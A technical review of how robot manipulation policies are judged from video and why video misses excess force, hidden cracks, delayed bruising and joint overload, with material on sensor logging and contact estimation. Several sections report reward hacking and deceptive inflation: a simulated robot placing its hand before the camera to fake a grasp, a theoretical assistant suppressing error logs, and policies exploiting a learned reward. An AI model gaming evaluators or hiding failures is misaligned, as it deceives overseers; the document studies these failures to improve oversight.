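# Physical harms that video of a robot does not show: excess force, object damage, hardware wear and near misses

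## How robot behaviour comes to be approved from video

Robots that learn to handle objects run on a policy, the learned program that turns a robot's observations into actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Developers usually begin by training the policy to imitate recordings of people steering the robot by remote control. They then improve it using its own recorded attempts at a task, called rollouts, and somebody has to decide which rollouts were good. People often judge them from video because it is quick and inexpensive. A video can show that a cup reached the shelf but does not measure how hard the robot's fingers pressed, so people may approve a rollout in which the robot cracked the cup or overloaded a joint.

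People supervise a robot as either operators or reviewers. An operator controls the robot while it acts and can stop or correct it. A reviewer judges the recorded rollout afterwards, when any damage has already happened. A reviewer who gives a score or chooses between two clips is also called a rater.

### Success labels and choices between clips

The simplest judgment is a yes or no for each rollout. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, used such judgments to train a VLA to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Their reward is 0 at the last step of a successful rollout, a large negative number at the last step of a failed one, and −1 at every other step, so a success that takes 800 steps scores higher than one that takes 1,000. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the robot's observations how many steps remain until success. If an action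 brings success closer than predicted by more than a set threshold, training marks it as good, and the policy learns to produce actions marked good. On the espresso and mixed-laundry tasks, this practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour.

None of these quantities includes force. The robot observed images from three cameras and its joint and gripper positions. Making espresso includes tamping the ground coffee and locking the filter holder into the machine. An attempt succeeded if the robot finished within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as dropping the holder or spilling. A robot that tamps twice as hard as it should gets the same label as one that tamps correctly, provided nothing visibly goes wrong.

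In this system, raters judged each rollout on several quality measures, which the team merged into one success label. Expert operators also watched some of the rollouts live and took over to correct mistakes. The team marked every correction as good for training, assuming that experts correct well, so if an operator presses too hard during a correction, the policy learns to press too hard as well.

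Many tasks have no clean line between success and failure, and there a choice between two clips is easier to give. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method that most later work builds on. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
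2. A person watches pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A reward model, a learned function that predicts how much people would approve, adjusts itself to fit the choices so far.

The fitting step rests on a formula for the chance that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the reward that the model assigns to each clip, summed over its length:

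$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If two clips have equal total predicted reward, each has a one-half chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring clip a chance of about 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. Raters could also call two clips equal or say that they could not compare them. Pairs they could not compare were left out of the data, so the reward did not reflect a rater's doubt about what happened in a clip.

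The method needs little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair, and 700 choices were enough to nearly match training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of the same work, describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 choices. Making those choices took a person less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, almost all of it scored only by the reward model.

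In these robot tasks, the reward model took the simulator's observations and the robot's actions as input, while the rater saw only the clip. Extra inputs do not help much on their own, because the reward model still learns from choices that people made without them. Even a model given every joint torque can learn to penalise force only where force coincided with something the raters could see.

Current reward models for robots, such as Robometer and RoboReward, often work directly from video. According to *Dream2Reward* (2026), Robometer combines frame-by-frame progress with preferences between whole rollouts. RoboReward learns from success labels and progress scores that people provide, according to *TOPReward* (2026). The *RoboReward* paper (2026) warns that even small reward errors can meaningfully affect how a policy improves. Researchers also rank finished policies by paired comparison.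 Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025), in *RoboArena*, gathered more than 600 such comparisons on physical robots at seven institutions, and *RobotArena $\infty$* (2025) has people compare two simulation videos and write down their reason. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lets annotators name the qualities they want to compare, which could include gentleness, though they would still have to perceive it to judge it.

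### What a camera records and what sensors record

A camera records how much light reaches each pixel, tens of times a second. A viewer can infer shape, motion and, roughly, distance from these images. Contact force, measured in newtons (N), is the push between the robot, or an object it holds, and another body. It is visible on video only when it makes something in view bend, slip or break.

A force-torque sensor at the wrist measures force along three axes and torque about them, often hundreds of times a second or more. The arm also provides proprioception, which is its own readings of joint position, speed, motor current and torque, though not every arm measures all four. Two grips on the same steel mug, one at 10 N and one at 60 N, can look identical on video but produce very different motor currents.

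### The 2017 grasping case

Approval from video had already gone wrong in the original experiments. OpenAI reports that one simulated robot, trained to grasp an object, learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Raters chose clips that looked like a grasp, so the reward model scored that appearance highly and the robot learned to produce it. Placing the hand in front of the object is presumably also easier to discover by trial and error than a real grasp. The announcement gives no rate for the failure.

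The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. A second camera to the side would probably have worked too. Neither would show the force on the steel mug, which looks the same from every angle at 10 N and at 60 N. Displaying the force on the video would help, but a sensor would have to measure it first.

### The argument in symbols

Let $\tau$ be a rollout, $o(\tau)$ its video and $f(\tau)$ the highest contact force in it. If reviewers judge only the video, their approval is some function $A(\tau) = a(o(\tau))$. Take two rollouts with the same video, where $f(\tau_1) = 10$ N and $f(\tau_2) = 60$ N. Then

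$$A(\tau_1) = a(o(\tau_1)) = a(o(\tau_2)) = A(\tau_2).$$

Force has dropped out. More reviewers, or more careful ones, would not bring it back.

Approval from video does not penalise unseen force, and it can favour force indirectly when gripping harder produces more visible successes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gentle grip carries the mug safely in 90% of rollouts and a hard grip in 98%. If each visible success earns 1 point, the hard grip wins by 0.98 to 0.90. Suppose also that the hard grip leaves a hairline crack in one mug out of ten, and that the owner would count each crack as a loss of 2 points. The hard grip's score is then 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78, below the gentle grip's 0.90, so training has selected the worse grip.

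Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a standard formula that makes the size of this effect easier to think about. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy before training and $r$ the reward, and let $\beta$ set how strongly training holds the policy close to its starting point. The best policy under that restraint produces each rollout with probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

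Under light optimisation (a large $\beta$), a type of outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all rollouts. If forceful and gentle successes look the same and receive the same reward, both become more frequent as training turns failures into successes, but their ratio stays fixed. If forceful successes finish sooner and the reward is higher for faster completion, the ratio of forceful to gentle successes rises, by a factor of about 2.7 when the reward advantage equals $\beta$.

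Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a different fault, opening the wrong drawer. They used Robometer's scores to train a policy to open the middle one of several drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, which on its own would suggest that training had worked, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials before training to 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores.

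Video does at least show when a robot chooses the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues propose running the initial policy once before training, labelling its rollouts, and checking whether the bad ones score higher than the rollouts they compete with. They note that on real hardware, a person can label the rollouts by watching the videos. Excess force is harder to check this way because that person would need the sensor record to label it.

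A policy that starts from careful demonstrations may rarely grip too hard, and a tight restraint can help keep it that way. Under the formula, an outcome with zero probability at the start stays at zero. But full retraining also creates behaviour that the initial policy never showed, and in the drawer experiments more cautious optimisation only slowed the growth of the bad outcome. A stronger reason to trust video review is that force often leaves visible traces, in which case the two videos differ and the equation above no longer applies. How often such traces help the reviewer depends on the harm and the object.

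None of this requires intent, because the formula depends only on how often an outcome occurs and how well it scores, not on what the policy represents or aims at. The policy that placed the hand in front of the object needed no concept of a camera or a rater.

### Feedback under partial observation

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general theory of this kind of failure. A person who sees only a rollout's observations forms a belief about what happened. Let $G$ be the rollout's true value, and let $G_{\text{obs}}$ be the value the person expects given that belief. Averaging $G$ and $G_{\text{obs}}$ over all of a policy's rollouts gives the policy's true value $J$ and its apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$. The paper's first result is that standard training on human choices selects the policies with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$ when each state always produces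 the same observation and comparisons are unlimited.

They then define two ways for this to go wrong, each relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: people overestimate the policy's rollouts by more on average, and its apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher.
- *Overjustification*: people underestimate its rollouts by less on average, and its true value $J$ is lower. The policy pays a real cost to make a good impression.

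The main theorem compares a policy that appears best but is not with one that is best but does not appear so, and proves that the first must have at least one of the two faults. "Deceptive" here refers to those two inequalities and does not imply intention.

Their small example comes from software. An assistant installs a driver, worth 1 point, and then tries to install a second package. Success there adds 10 points and a logged failure costs 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure costs 5 + $r$, because users dislike hidden errors. The user reads only the log. When it mentions nothing after the driver, the user believes with probability $p_H$ that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise that it simply stopped. With a 50% chance of success and $r$ = 5, their formulas give:

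| Policy | True value | Apparent value at $p_H$ = 0.2 | Apparent value at $p_H$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hide errors | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Hiding is favoured whenever $p_H$ is below $5/(5+r)$, which is one half here. A crack on the far side of a mug corresponds to the suppressed message. More suspicion helps in this example, but a rater who distrusts every clean-looking grasp also marks down the gentle ones, because gentle and damaging grasps look the same.

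A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could correct for this only in part. Lang and colleagues prove that raters' choices determine the true values only up to a constant and an "ambiguity", which is any change in the values that averages to zero under the raters' beliefs. For example, raters watching a clean grasp might think it 80% likely to be gentle and 20% likely to be too hard. Values of 1 for gentle and −1 for hard average to 0.6. So do values of 0.5 for gentle and 1 for hard, which reward the harm. Raters would make the same choices from such videos under either set of values, so a developer could not tell from those choices which set was the true one. The theory idealises raters by assuming they hold probabilities over complete histories of a scene, which people do not, but Lang and colleagues expect real raters to do at least as badly.

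In a later paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe raters as judging a rollout by a few features they believe it has. In one example, a reviewer of computer code misses a security flaw, so the feedback does not show how much the reviewer minds such flaws. Feedback on one more piece of code, in which the reviewer does spot the flaw, is enough to show this, provided the developer knows what the reviewer believed in each case. By the same reasoning, feedback on a modest number of rollouts whose force the reviewers know could show how much they mind excess force.

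Applying that value to a new rollout still requires knowing whether the force was excessive. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that a reward model which scores each observation by itself cannot distinguish cases that look the same. A model that keeps a running estimate of the hidden state can distinguish them to the extent that its estimate is accurate. Video of a hard grip on a steel mug provides no evidence for that estimate, but the motor current does.

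## Deciding which harms the camera can show

Whether video is enough depends on the harm, the object and the camera. A crushed strawberry is easy to see, but a joint working at twice its rated torque looks normal. Before reviewers judge any rollouts, whoever runs the review can sort the harms that matter into four groups: visible at once, visible from another angle or at a higher frame rate, visible only later, and never visible.

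### A sorting procedure

The procedure takes one harm at a time, for a particular object and camera position.

1. State the harm as a physical event with a size, such as "the fingers squeeze the mug with more than 30 N". "Rough handling" is too vague to sort.
2. Ask what the event changes that light could reveal, such as a shape, a position or a colour. If nothing changes on the outside, the harm is never visible.
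3. Ask when the change appears. If it appears after the recording ends, the harm is visible only later.
4. Ask whether the camera in use would catch the change. That takes a clear line of sight, a change at least a pixel or two across, and a change that lasts as long as the gap between frames. If this camera would miss it but another practical camera would not, the harm belongs in the second group. If every practical camera would miss it, the harm is never visible.
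5. Test whatever remains before calling it visible at once. Stage the harm on spare objects with a force sensor running, film harmless versions of the same movements, and ask a reviewer to pick out the harmful clip in 20 pairs. Someone who guesses gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A score near 10 means the harm belongs in a less visible group.

Which group a harm belongs in can depend on its severity. A reviewer will notice a shattered mug but miss a hairline crack, so it is safer to sort each harm by the likely form that is hardest to see. The table gives the usual grouping for one fixed camera about a metre away. A near miss here is an approach closer than the required safety distance, without contact.

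| Harm | Usual group | What hides it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crushing | Visible at once, if the object is soft and in view | Fingers cover the contact area; stiff packaging keeps its shape around broken contents | A second angle; opening the package |
| Hidden cracks | Another angle if the crack reaches the surface; otherwise later or never | The crack faces away, lies inside, or is thinner than a pixel | Close inspection; a leak test |
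| Bruising | Only later | The skin stays intact while the tissue below changes | Inspection after hours, days or weeks |
| Joint overload | Never | The arm barely bends as torque rises | Joint torque or motor current |
| Excess speed | Another angle or a higher frame rate | Movement towards the camera; too few frames | Joint speed readings |
| Near misses | Another angle | One camera gives a poor measure of depth | A second camera or a distance sensor |

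Joint overload is among the harms that video never shows, because an arm pressing down on a table holds almost the same pose at 20 N and at 200 N. Video partly shows excess speed and near misses, but near people even small errors in estimating depth and speed matter.

### Occlusion

A gripper covers the surface it presses on, so damage often starts where an outside camera cannot see it. The rest of the arm also gets in the way. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) reports that a moving arm blurred the colour image, added noise to nearby depth measurements and could hide the apples altogether. The robot therefore takes a new image only after an arm has moved aside.

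Waiting for a clear view works for finding the next apple, but by then the moment of contact has passed. A reviewer can still look for damage from the contact. If the robot turns the object in front of the camera before putting it down, the video can show a crack on the far side, as long as the crack is wide enough for the camera to resolve.

### Stiffness

How far a given force moves a surface depends on the surface's stiffness, the force needed to push it in by 1 mm. Consider a camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view and an image 640 pixels wide. At a distance of 1 m the image spans

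$$2 \times 1\ \text{m} \times \tan 30^\circ \approx 1.155\ \text{m},$$

so each pixel covers about 1.8 mm. If a robot presses 45 N too hard on a surface of stiffness 50 N/mm, the surface moves an extra 45/50 = 0.9 mm, which is half a pixel. More generally, for an extra force $\Delta F$, stiffness $k$, distance $d$, field of view $\theta$ and image width of $N$ pixels,

$$\text{shift in pixels} = \frac{\Delta F}{k} \times \frac{N}{2d\tan(\theta/2)}.$$

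Here, it would take 90 N to shift the surface by one pixel. On foam with a stiffness of 1 N/mm, 1.8 N would do the same. A higher-resolution image or a closer camera makes the shift larger in pixels. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, the 45 N error moves the surface one and a half pixels. From 10 cm away, the original camera would show that error as a shift of five pixels, if the fingers didn't block its view of that spot.

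Software can sometimes detect a half-pixel shift, because it can track a sharp, still edge to a fraction of a pixel, but a person watching compressed video of a moving hand has little chance of noticing it. Even a perfect measurement of the movement doesn't give the force unless the stiffness is known, because 0.9 mm means 45 N on this surface and 4.5 N on one a tenth as stiff. The formula also assumes that the surface moves across the image, and the shift is much smaller if the surface moves directly away from the camera.

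### Short impacts

At 30 frames a second, a new frame starts every 33 ms, so an impact lasting 10 ms can begin and end between two frames. With a very fast shutter, the chance that any frame catches it is 10/33, or about 30%. Keeping the shutter open for 10 ms raises the chance to about 60% but blurs fast movement. A camera running at 100 frames a second would catch every such impact in at least one frame. Recording ten frames of each impact would require about 1,000 frames a second.

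The frames before and after an impact show the change in speed. Suppose 2 kg of moving arm hits a box at 0.5 m/s and stops. The average force is 100 N if the arm stops in 10 ms and 50 N if it stops in 20 ms. Both impacts can fall between the same two frames, so they could look identical in ordinary video even though one force was twice the other.

### Delayed damage in picked fruit

Some harm becomes visible only after the recording ends, so no camera position can show it. Fruit is the best-documented case. In *Damage–Safety Trade-Offs in the Transition of Apple Harvesting Methods*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that an apple bruises when squeezing or striking it ruptures cells beneath the intact skin. Enzymes then meet oxygen and other compounds that the cell structure had kept away from them, and the flesh turns brown. Spectral measurements of bruised apples keep changing for two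 weeks. They conclude that inspection at harvest cannot capture the full risk of a picking method, yet most studies of harvesting robots still use picking success as their main measure.

The forces involved can be small. Myers, Gunderman and Threlfall measured how hard people's fingers press when picking blackberries and found 0.77 N at the thumb, roughly the weight of 80 grams, and 0.37 N at the middle finger. They stored the berries at 2 °C for 21 days, then checked them for leakage, decay and red drupelet reversion, in which a blackberry's small beads turn from black back to red. Reversion stayed below 8%.

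*Berry Twist* (Elfferich, Shahabi and colleagues, 2024) reports that this reddening typically appears within 24 hours of the fruit entering cool storage. It cites an experiment in which 85% of handled fruit reddened, against 6% of unhandled fruit. The gap between 85% and 8% suggests that variety, handling and scoring method all matter. In trials described in the Arkansas Agricultural Experiment Station's *Building a Robotic Hand to Pick Blackberries*, fruit picked with a three-pronged silicone gripper in 2021 had 11% more leakage and 7% more reversion than hand-picked fruit.

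*Tendon-Driven Soft Robotic Gripper for Berry Harvesting* (2021) describes a gripper with force feedback that can apply as little as 0.5 N with a mean error of 0.046 N. However, Elfferich and colleagues note that the hard support behind the force sensor damaged the berry.

Bruises can appear days after a tomato is picked, so a reviewer watching video of the picking would miss them. *ANGEL* (Patel, Vazquez Pantoja and colleagues, 2025) tested a soft gripper that closes like a drawstring bag. A person held it up to each tomato and pulled, but it closed automatically. None of the 56 tomatoes had visible damage at picking. Five days later, 8.6% of the 23 medium tomatoes and 9.0% of the 33 small ones had bruises, which comes to five tomatoes.

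Patel and colleagues had also pressed other tomatoes until they burst or bruised irreversibly. The forces they recorded with the gripper stayed well below that level, but bruises still appeared later, likely for two reasons. They had based the damage threshold, the smallest force that harms the object in that grip, on damage they could see at the time. They had also recorded the upward pull needed to detach the tomato, which may differ from the squeeze on its sides. They found no published bruise rate for hand-picked tomatoes to compare with, so the gripper may not have caused all five bruises.

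In *Robotic Cultivation of Pome Fruit*, Schouterden, Verbiest and colleagues (2021) used a robot arm to pick pears at three grip settings. Immediately after picking, only the highest setting had caused visible damage. After four days at room temperature, new damage had appeared at all three. The test is weak evidence of how often ordinary pears would bruise, because it used only three pears per setting and the team chose very ripe ones to magnify differences between the grippers being tested. But it does show that a harmful setting can look safe if the fruit is only checked on the day it is picked.

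For goods like these, a success label should stay provisional until someone inspects the object after the usual delay. This requires marking each object so that its later condition can be matched to its rollout. Inspecting a random sample would take less work and would still give a damage rate for the policy.

### Better cameras and better judges

Closer, faster and more numerous cameras make more harms visible, and other kinds of camera can show harms that these miss. In *Classification Learning of Latent Bruise Damage to Apples*, researchers dropped a 64-gram steel ball onto apples from heights of 2 to 32 cm. The bruises were invisible to the naked eye, but short-wave infrared images taken about an hour later showed them beneath the skin. Such a camera can reveal some bruises without a wait of days.

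A person or a model still has to interpret the images, and developers increasingly use vision-language models, which take images and text and return text. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, September 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. Each model received the instruction and images for an attempt and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that it identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, or about one wrong answer in four. Five models built to detect robot failures each scored below the general-purpose model it was based on.

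Scores varied widely with the evidence a task required. They reached 0.95 where a model could judge the outcome from which object had moved. On a set of assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated, no model exceeded 0.60 and the average was 0.52. The models saw each assembly attempt from two outside views and a wrist view, so a lack of camera angles does not easily explain the low scores. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that the models may also have lacked knowledge of that assembly board or struggled with its small parts.

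When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer "success". In the first camera's view of one clip, a gripper appears to hold some grapes, but two other cameras show the grapes still lying on the table. The model answered that the robot had succeeded, despite having all three views. If a developer uses such answers as rewards, training reinforces the failed grasp, much as it reinforced placing the hand in front of the camera in 2017.

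Cropping the video to the area that decides the outcome raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points and its assembly score from 0.57 to 0.59. The best assembly score from any of these image changes was 0.65, from another model given the full frame with everything outside the relevant area blacked out. Stronger models have come out since and may score higher. But *FailBench* is an easier test than a safety review, since its labels record whether the task succeeded and not whether the robot damaged anything. Four of its sources recorded force or sound, but the test left these signals out, so it does not show how much they would help.

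### Hovering and pressing

A robot wiping a whiteboard can make the right movement without touching the board. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Force-Reactive Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, tested this with a humanoid robot that had a camera and a force-torque sensor at each wrist. They trained policies on demonstrations recorded with the same kind of gripper and sensor, then moved the board 3 cm closer or farther away. A robot that repeated the demonstrated path would then press too hard or miss the board.

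The policy that both sensed and commanded force erased the marked strip in 8 of 10 rollouts. A policy that used only images and positions succeeded in 3 of 10 and usually hovered above the surface. A policy that could sense force but not command it succeeded only 4 times, because it detected weak contact but could not press harder. A policy that could command force but not sense it succeeded 7 times, though it kept wiping the air when the board was farther away.

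Ten rollouts per policy is a small test, and a gap as large as 8 to 3 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Across this task and two others, pushing a heavy frame and turning a box, the totals were 24 of 30 and 8 of 30, a gap much less likely to arise by chance. The team concludes that images alone do not distinguish hovering from pressing.

That conclusion applies to a policy choosing its next movement, whereas a reviewer can see the board afterwards. If ink remains, the robot pressed too lightly. Pressing too hard leaves the board as clean as pressing correctly, unless it scratches the surface. Task outcomes therefore tend to show too little force more readily than too much.

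### Force estimated from a bending gripper

The best evidence that a camera can show force comes from *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), which estimated grip force from video of a soft Fin Ray gripper. The fingers act as a spring and bend in view of a close-up wrist camera. This avoids the problem of judging force on a stiff object from a metre away.

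The method still needs a force sensor to collect training data. The team pressed the gripper against 19 printed shapes mounted on a sensor and recorded 47.5 minutes of video alongside the sensor's readings. Software isolated the fingers in each image and kept only their edges, and a network learned to predict the force from those edges. On three new recordings with 442 frames in total, the network's estimates were off by 0.91 N on average, compared with 4.20 N for estimates from the gripper's motor current. The motor-current estimates often indicated a substantial force when the true force was near zero.

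Chen and colleagues then used the estimates to label 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks. They trained a policy to propose actions along with the force expected from each, and had the robot choose whichever of 32 proposals was closest to a target force. This raised success from 7 to 13 of 15 attempts at lifting an empty drinks can, and from 0 to 11 of 15 at picking a berry, compared with taking a single proposal from the same policy. The team reports no visible damage in the successful examples, but some berries could have bruised later.

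An error of 0.91 N is small enough to be useful for the can, where the policy's predicted forces ranged from about 4.5 to 6.4 N, but it is larger than the 0.77 N that a person's thumb applies to a blackberry. The method requires a gripper that bends visibly, a clear close-up view of it and calibration against a real sensor. It estimates the squeezing force but not sideways forces or twisting.

Where those conditions hold, a developer could run the same estimator over recorded wrist-camera video and give reviewers a force estimate for each grip. Rigid metal fingers gripping a steel mug would bend too little for the estimator to work. It also would not detect an overloaded shoulder joint or a knock from the robot's elbow, since both can happen without bending the fingers.

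## Recording force, torque and joint data, and reading hardware wear from them

When a robot overloads a shoulder joint or knocks something with its elbow, the torque in its arm joints changes. Finding such events afterwards depends on which signals the robot stored, how often it stored them, and whether their timestamps match the video's.

### What each sensor measures and misses

Torque, measured in newton-metres (Nm), is a force multiplied by its distance from the joint. The rates and errors below are rough figures for common hardware, and figures from a sensor's own data sheet should replace them.

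| Sensor | What it measures | Typical rate | Typical error | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist force-torque sensor | Net force and torque on everything beyond the wrist | 100 to several thousand Hz | 1–2% of full range, plus drift | The squeeze between the fingers; contact on the arm |
| Joint torque sensors | Torque at each joint, after the gear | About 1,000 Hz | A few tenths of a Nm | The squeeze between the fingers; forces with no leverage on any joint |
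| Motor current | Torque at the motor, before the gear | 100 to 1,000 Hz | Often 10–30%, mainly from gear friction | Light contact |
| Tactile skin (a pressure-sensitive layer) | Pressure, and where it acts | 30 to several hundred Hz | Often 10% or more | Contact anywhere it does not cover |
| Accelerometer | Jolts and vibration | 1,000 Hz or more | Small for acceleration; large for force unless the moving mass is known | Steady pressing |

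The wrist sensor can't measure how hard the gripper squeezes the steel mug. The two fingers push on the mug from opposite sides, and the pushes cancel before they reach the wrist, so the sensor gives the same reading for a 10 N grip and a 60 N grip. To record grip force, a robot needs tactile pads on its fingers or a log of the gripper's motor current, which is less accurate.

Motor current is easy to record because the motor controller already measures it, but friction in the gear between the motor and the joint reduces the torque that reaches the joint. Harmonic Drive (2014), a maker of robot gears, gives an example in which a gear delivers 19.6 Nm at 73% efficiency. Multiplying the motor's torque by the gear ratio and ignoring friction would give 26.8 Nm, which is 37% too high. Efficiency also changes with temperature, so the same push takes a different current when the robot is cold than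 when it is warm.

Some designs combine sensors to cover these gaps. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) adds a force-torque sensor at the robot's base, which registers contact on any link and helps locate the contact. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) adds inertial readings to joint readings to detect contact quickly without losing robustness.

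### Sampling rates, clocks and gaps

Suppose an impact lasts 10 ms and its force rises and falls like half a sine wave. A sensor sampling at 100 Hz takes one reading during the impact, and about one time in three that reading is less than half the true peak. At 1,000 Hz, the largest reading is within about 2% of the peak. A log that keeps only one reading per policy step misses four out of five such impacts if the policy runs at 20 Hz. Storing the highest reading since the previous step fixes this and adds little data.

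The signals also need a shared clock. A gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels 5 cm in 100 ms, so if the video lags the force log by 100 ms, a 60 N spike can appear to come from contact with the wrong object. The recording computer should stamp every reading and frame with the time of capture, because the delay before data arrives varies. To check the alignment, the operator can tap the gripper on the table in view of the camera and confirm that the force spike lines up with the frame that shows the tap. A second tap at the end of the recording shows whether the clocks have drifted apart.

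Small delays between the robot's own signals also matter. In *Robot Collisions*, Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017) simulated a moving arm that touched nothing and introduced one fault at a time. A delay in the torque reading and the filters applied to torque and speed were among the faults that most distorted the estimate of contact.

Logs can also have gaps. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) reports frequent missed readings from a robot hand, and consistent failures in some motor readings. In *The Open Ant* (2026), Lupu, Spieler and colleagues traced brief communication dropouts on a small walking robot to drops in supply voltage, probably caused by vibration loosening a power connector. Such gaps may cluster in the roughest moments, which a reviewer most needs to see. The log should mark a missing reading as missing, because repeating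 the last value hides any sudden change during the gap.

### Estimating contact without a force sensor

A robot with no force sensor at the point of contact can estimate the contact force by comparing the torque a joint supplies with the torque the movement should need according to a model. Suppose a shoulder joint needs 30 Nm to hold the arm still against gravity, but the joint sensor reads 42 Nm. If the hand is 0.6 m out from the shoulder and is pushing up on the underside of a shelf, the extra 12 Nm corresponds to a force of 12/0.6 = 20 N.

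For a moving arm, the model has to include acceleration. Let $q$ be the joint angles, $\dot q$ their speeds and $\ddot q$ their accelerations. Leaving friction aside for now, the motion follows

$$M(q)\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\dot q + g(q) = \tau + \tau_{\text{ext}},$$

where $M$ is the arm's inertia, $C$ covers the forces that moving joints exert on each other, $g$ is gravity, $\tau$ is the torque the joints supply and $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ is the torque from contact. Rearranging gives measured torque minus predicted torque:

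$$\tau - \big[M(q)\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\dot q + g(q)\big] = -\tau_{\text{ext}}.$$

The minus sign appears because the robot pushes on the object as hard as the object pushes back.

The acceleration $\ddot q$ is hard to obtain accurately because most robots measure only joint angle, and differentiating angle twice magnifies noise. At 1,000 readings a second, an error of 0.00001 radians in the latest angle shifts the calculated acceleration by 10 radians per second squared. With an inertia of 1 kg m², that creates a false contact torque of 10 Nm. Haddadin and colleagues consider the direct calculation unusable in practice for this reason.

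The momentum observer avoids the second differentiation. It tracks the arm's generalized momentum, $p = M(q)\dot q$, which needs speed but not acceleration. Differentiating $p$ on paper, substituting the equation of motion and using the identity $\dot M = C + C^{\top}$ gives

$$\dot p = \tau + \tau_{\text{ext}} - \beta, \qquad \beta = g(q) - C(q,\dot q)^{\top}\dot q.$$

Without contact, the momentum at any moment should equal its starting value plus the accumulated effect of $\tau - \beta$. Any difference must come from outside. The observer turns that difference into an estimate $r$:

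$$r(t) = K\left[p(t) - p(0) - \int_0^t (\tau - \beta + r)\,ds\right].$$

Differentiating this line shows how the estimate behaves:

$$\dot r = K(\tau_{\text{ext}} - r).$$

So the estimate $r$ moves towards the true contact torque, faster with a larger gain $K$. If a constant contact torque begins at time zero, $r$ reaches a fraction $1 - e^{-Kt}$ of it by time $t$.

That delay makes the observer much better at measuring a sustained push than a brief impact. Haddadin and colleagues put the usable gain on their lightweight arm at 25 to 75 per second, because higher gains let through too much noise. At those gains, the estimate reaches only 22% to 53% of a constant torque after 10 ms, but more than 99% after 200 ms. Near-immediate detection would take a gain of at least 500 per second. *Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation*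 (2026) describes the same trade-off in a more elaborate observer. On its wheeled-legged robot, the estimate also combines contact force at the hand with force from the ground, so software has to separate the two.

Haddadin and colleagues also drove the arm into a crash-test dummy's head at 2 m/s. Contact lasted about 10 ms, but the estimate started to rise significantly only about 5 ms after the force did, because the arm's joints and links flex before their sensors detect the impact. The peak recorded in such a log is therefore likely to be late and too low.

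The estimate also shows roughly where the contact occurred. A push on the forearm loads the joints between the forearm and the base but not the wrist joints beyond it. If the shoulder and elbow estimates jump while the wrist joint estimates and wrist sensor readings show no change, the contact was probably on the arm.

A simpler observer tracks the arm's energy instead of its momentum, but it cannot detect when a motionless arm is pressing hard, because a force on a motionless arm transfers no energy. In an experiment by Haddadin and colleagues, it missed forces applied while the robot was at rest. The momentum observer can detect such forces.

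### The smallest contact the estimate can show

Because the model is imperfect, $r$ is never exactly zero, even when nothing is touching the arm. Haddadin and colleagues set the detection threshold by moving the arm freely for a while, taking the largest value of $r$ at each joint and adding a small safety margin. Any contact that keeps $r$ below the threshold goes undetected.

Friction and payload are often the largest errors. If the model is wrong about the carried mass by $\Delta m$ at a horizontal distance $L$ from the joint, gravity alone produces a false torque of $\Delta m\, g_0 L$, where $g_0$ is 9.81 m/s². With a friction error $\tau_f$ and a safety margin $\varepsilon$, the smallest detectable force at distance $d$ from the joint is about

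$$F_{\min} = \frac{\tau_f + \Delta m\, g_0 L + \varepsilon}{d}.$$

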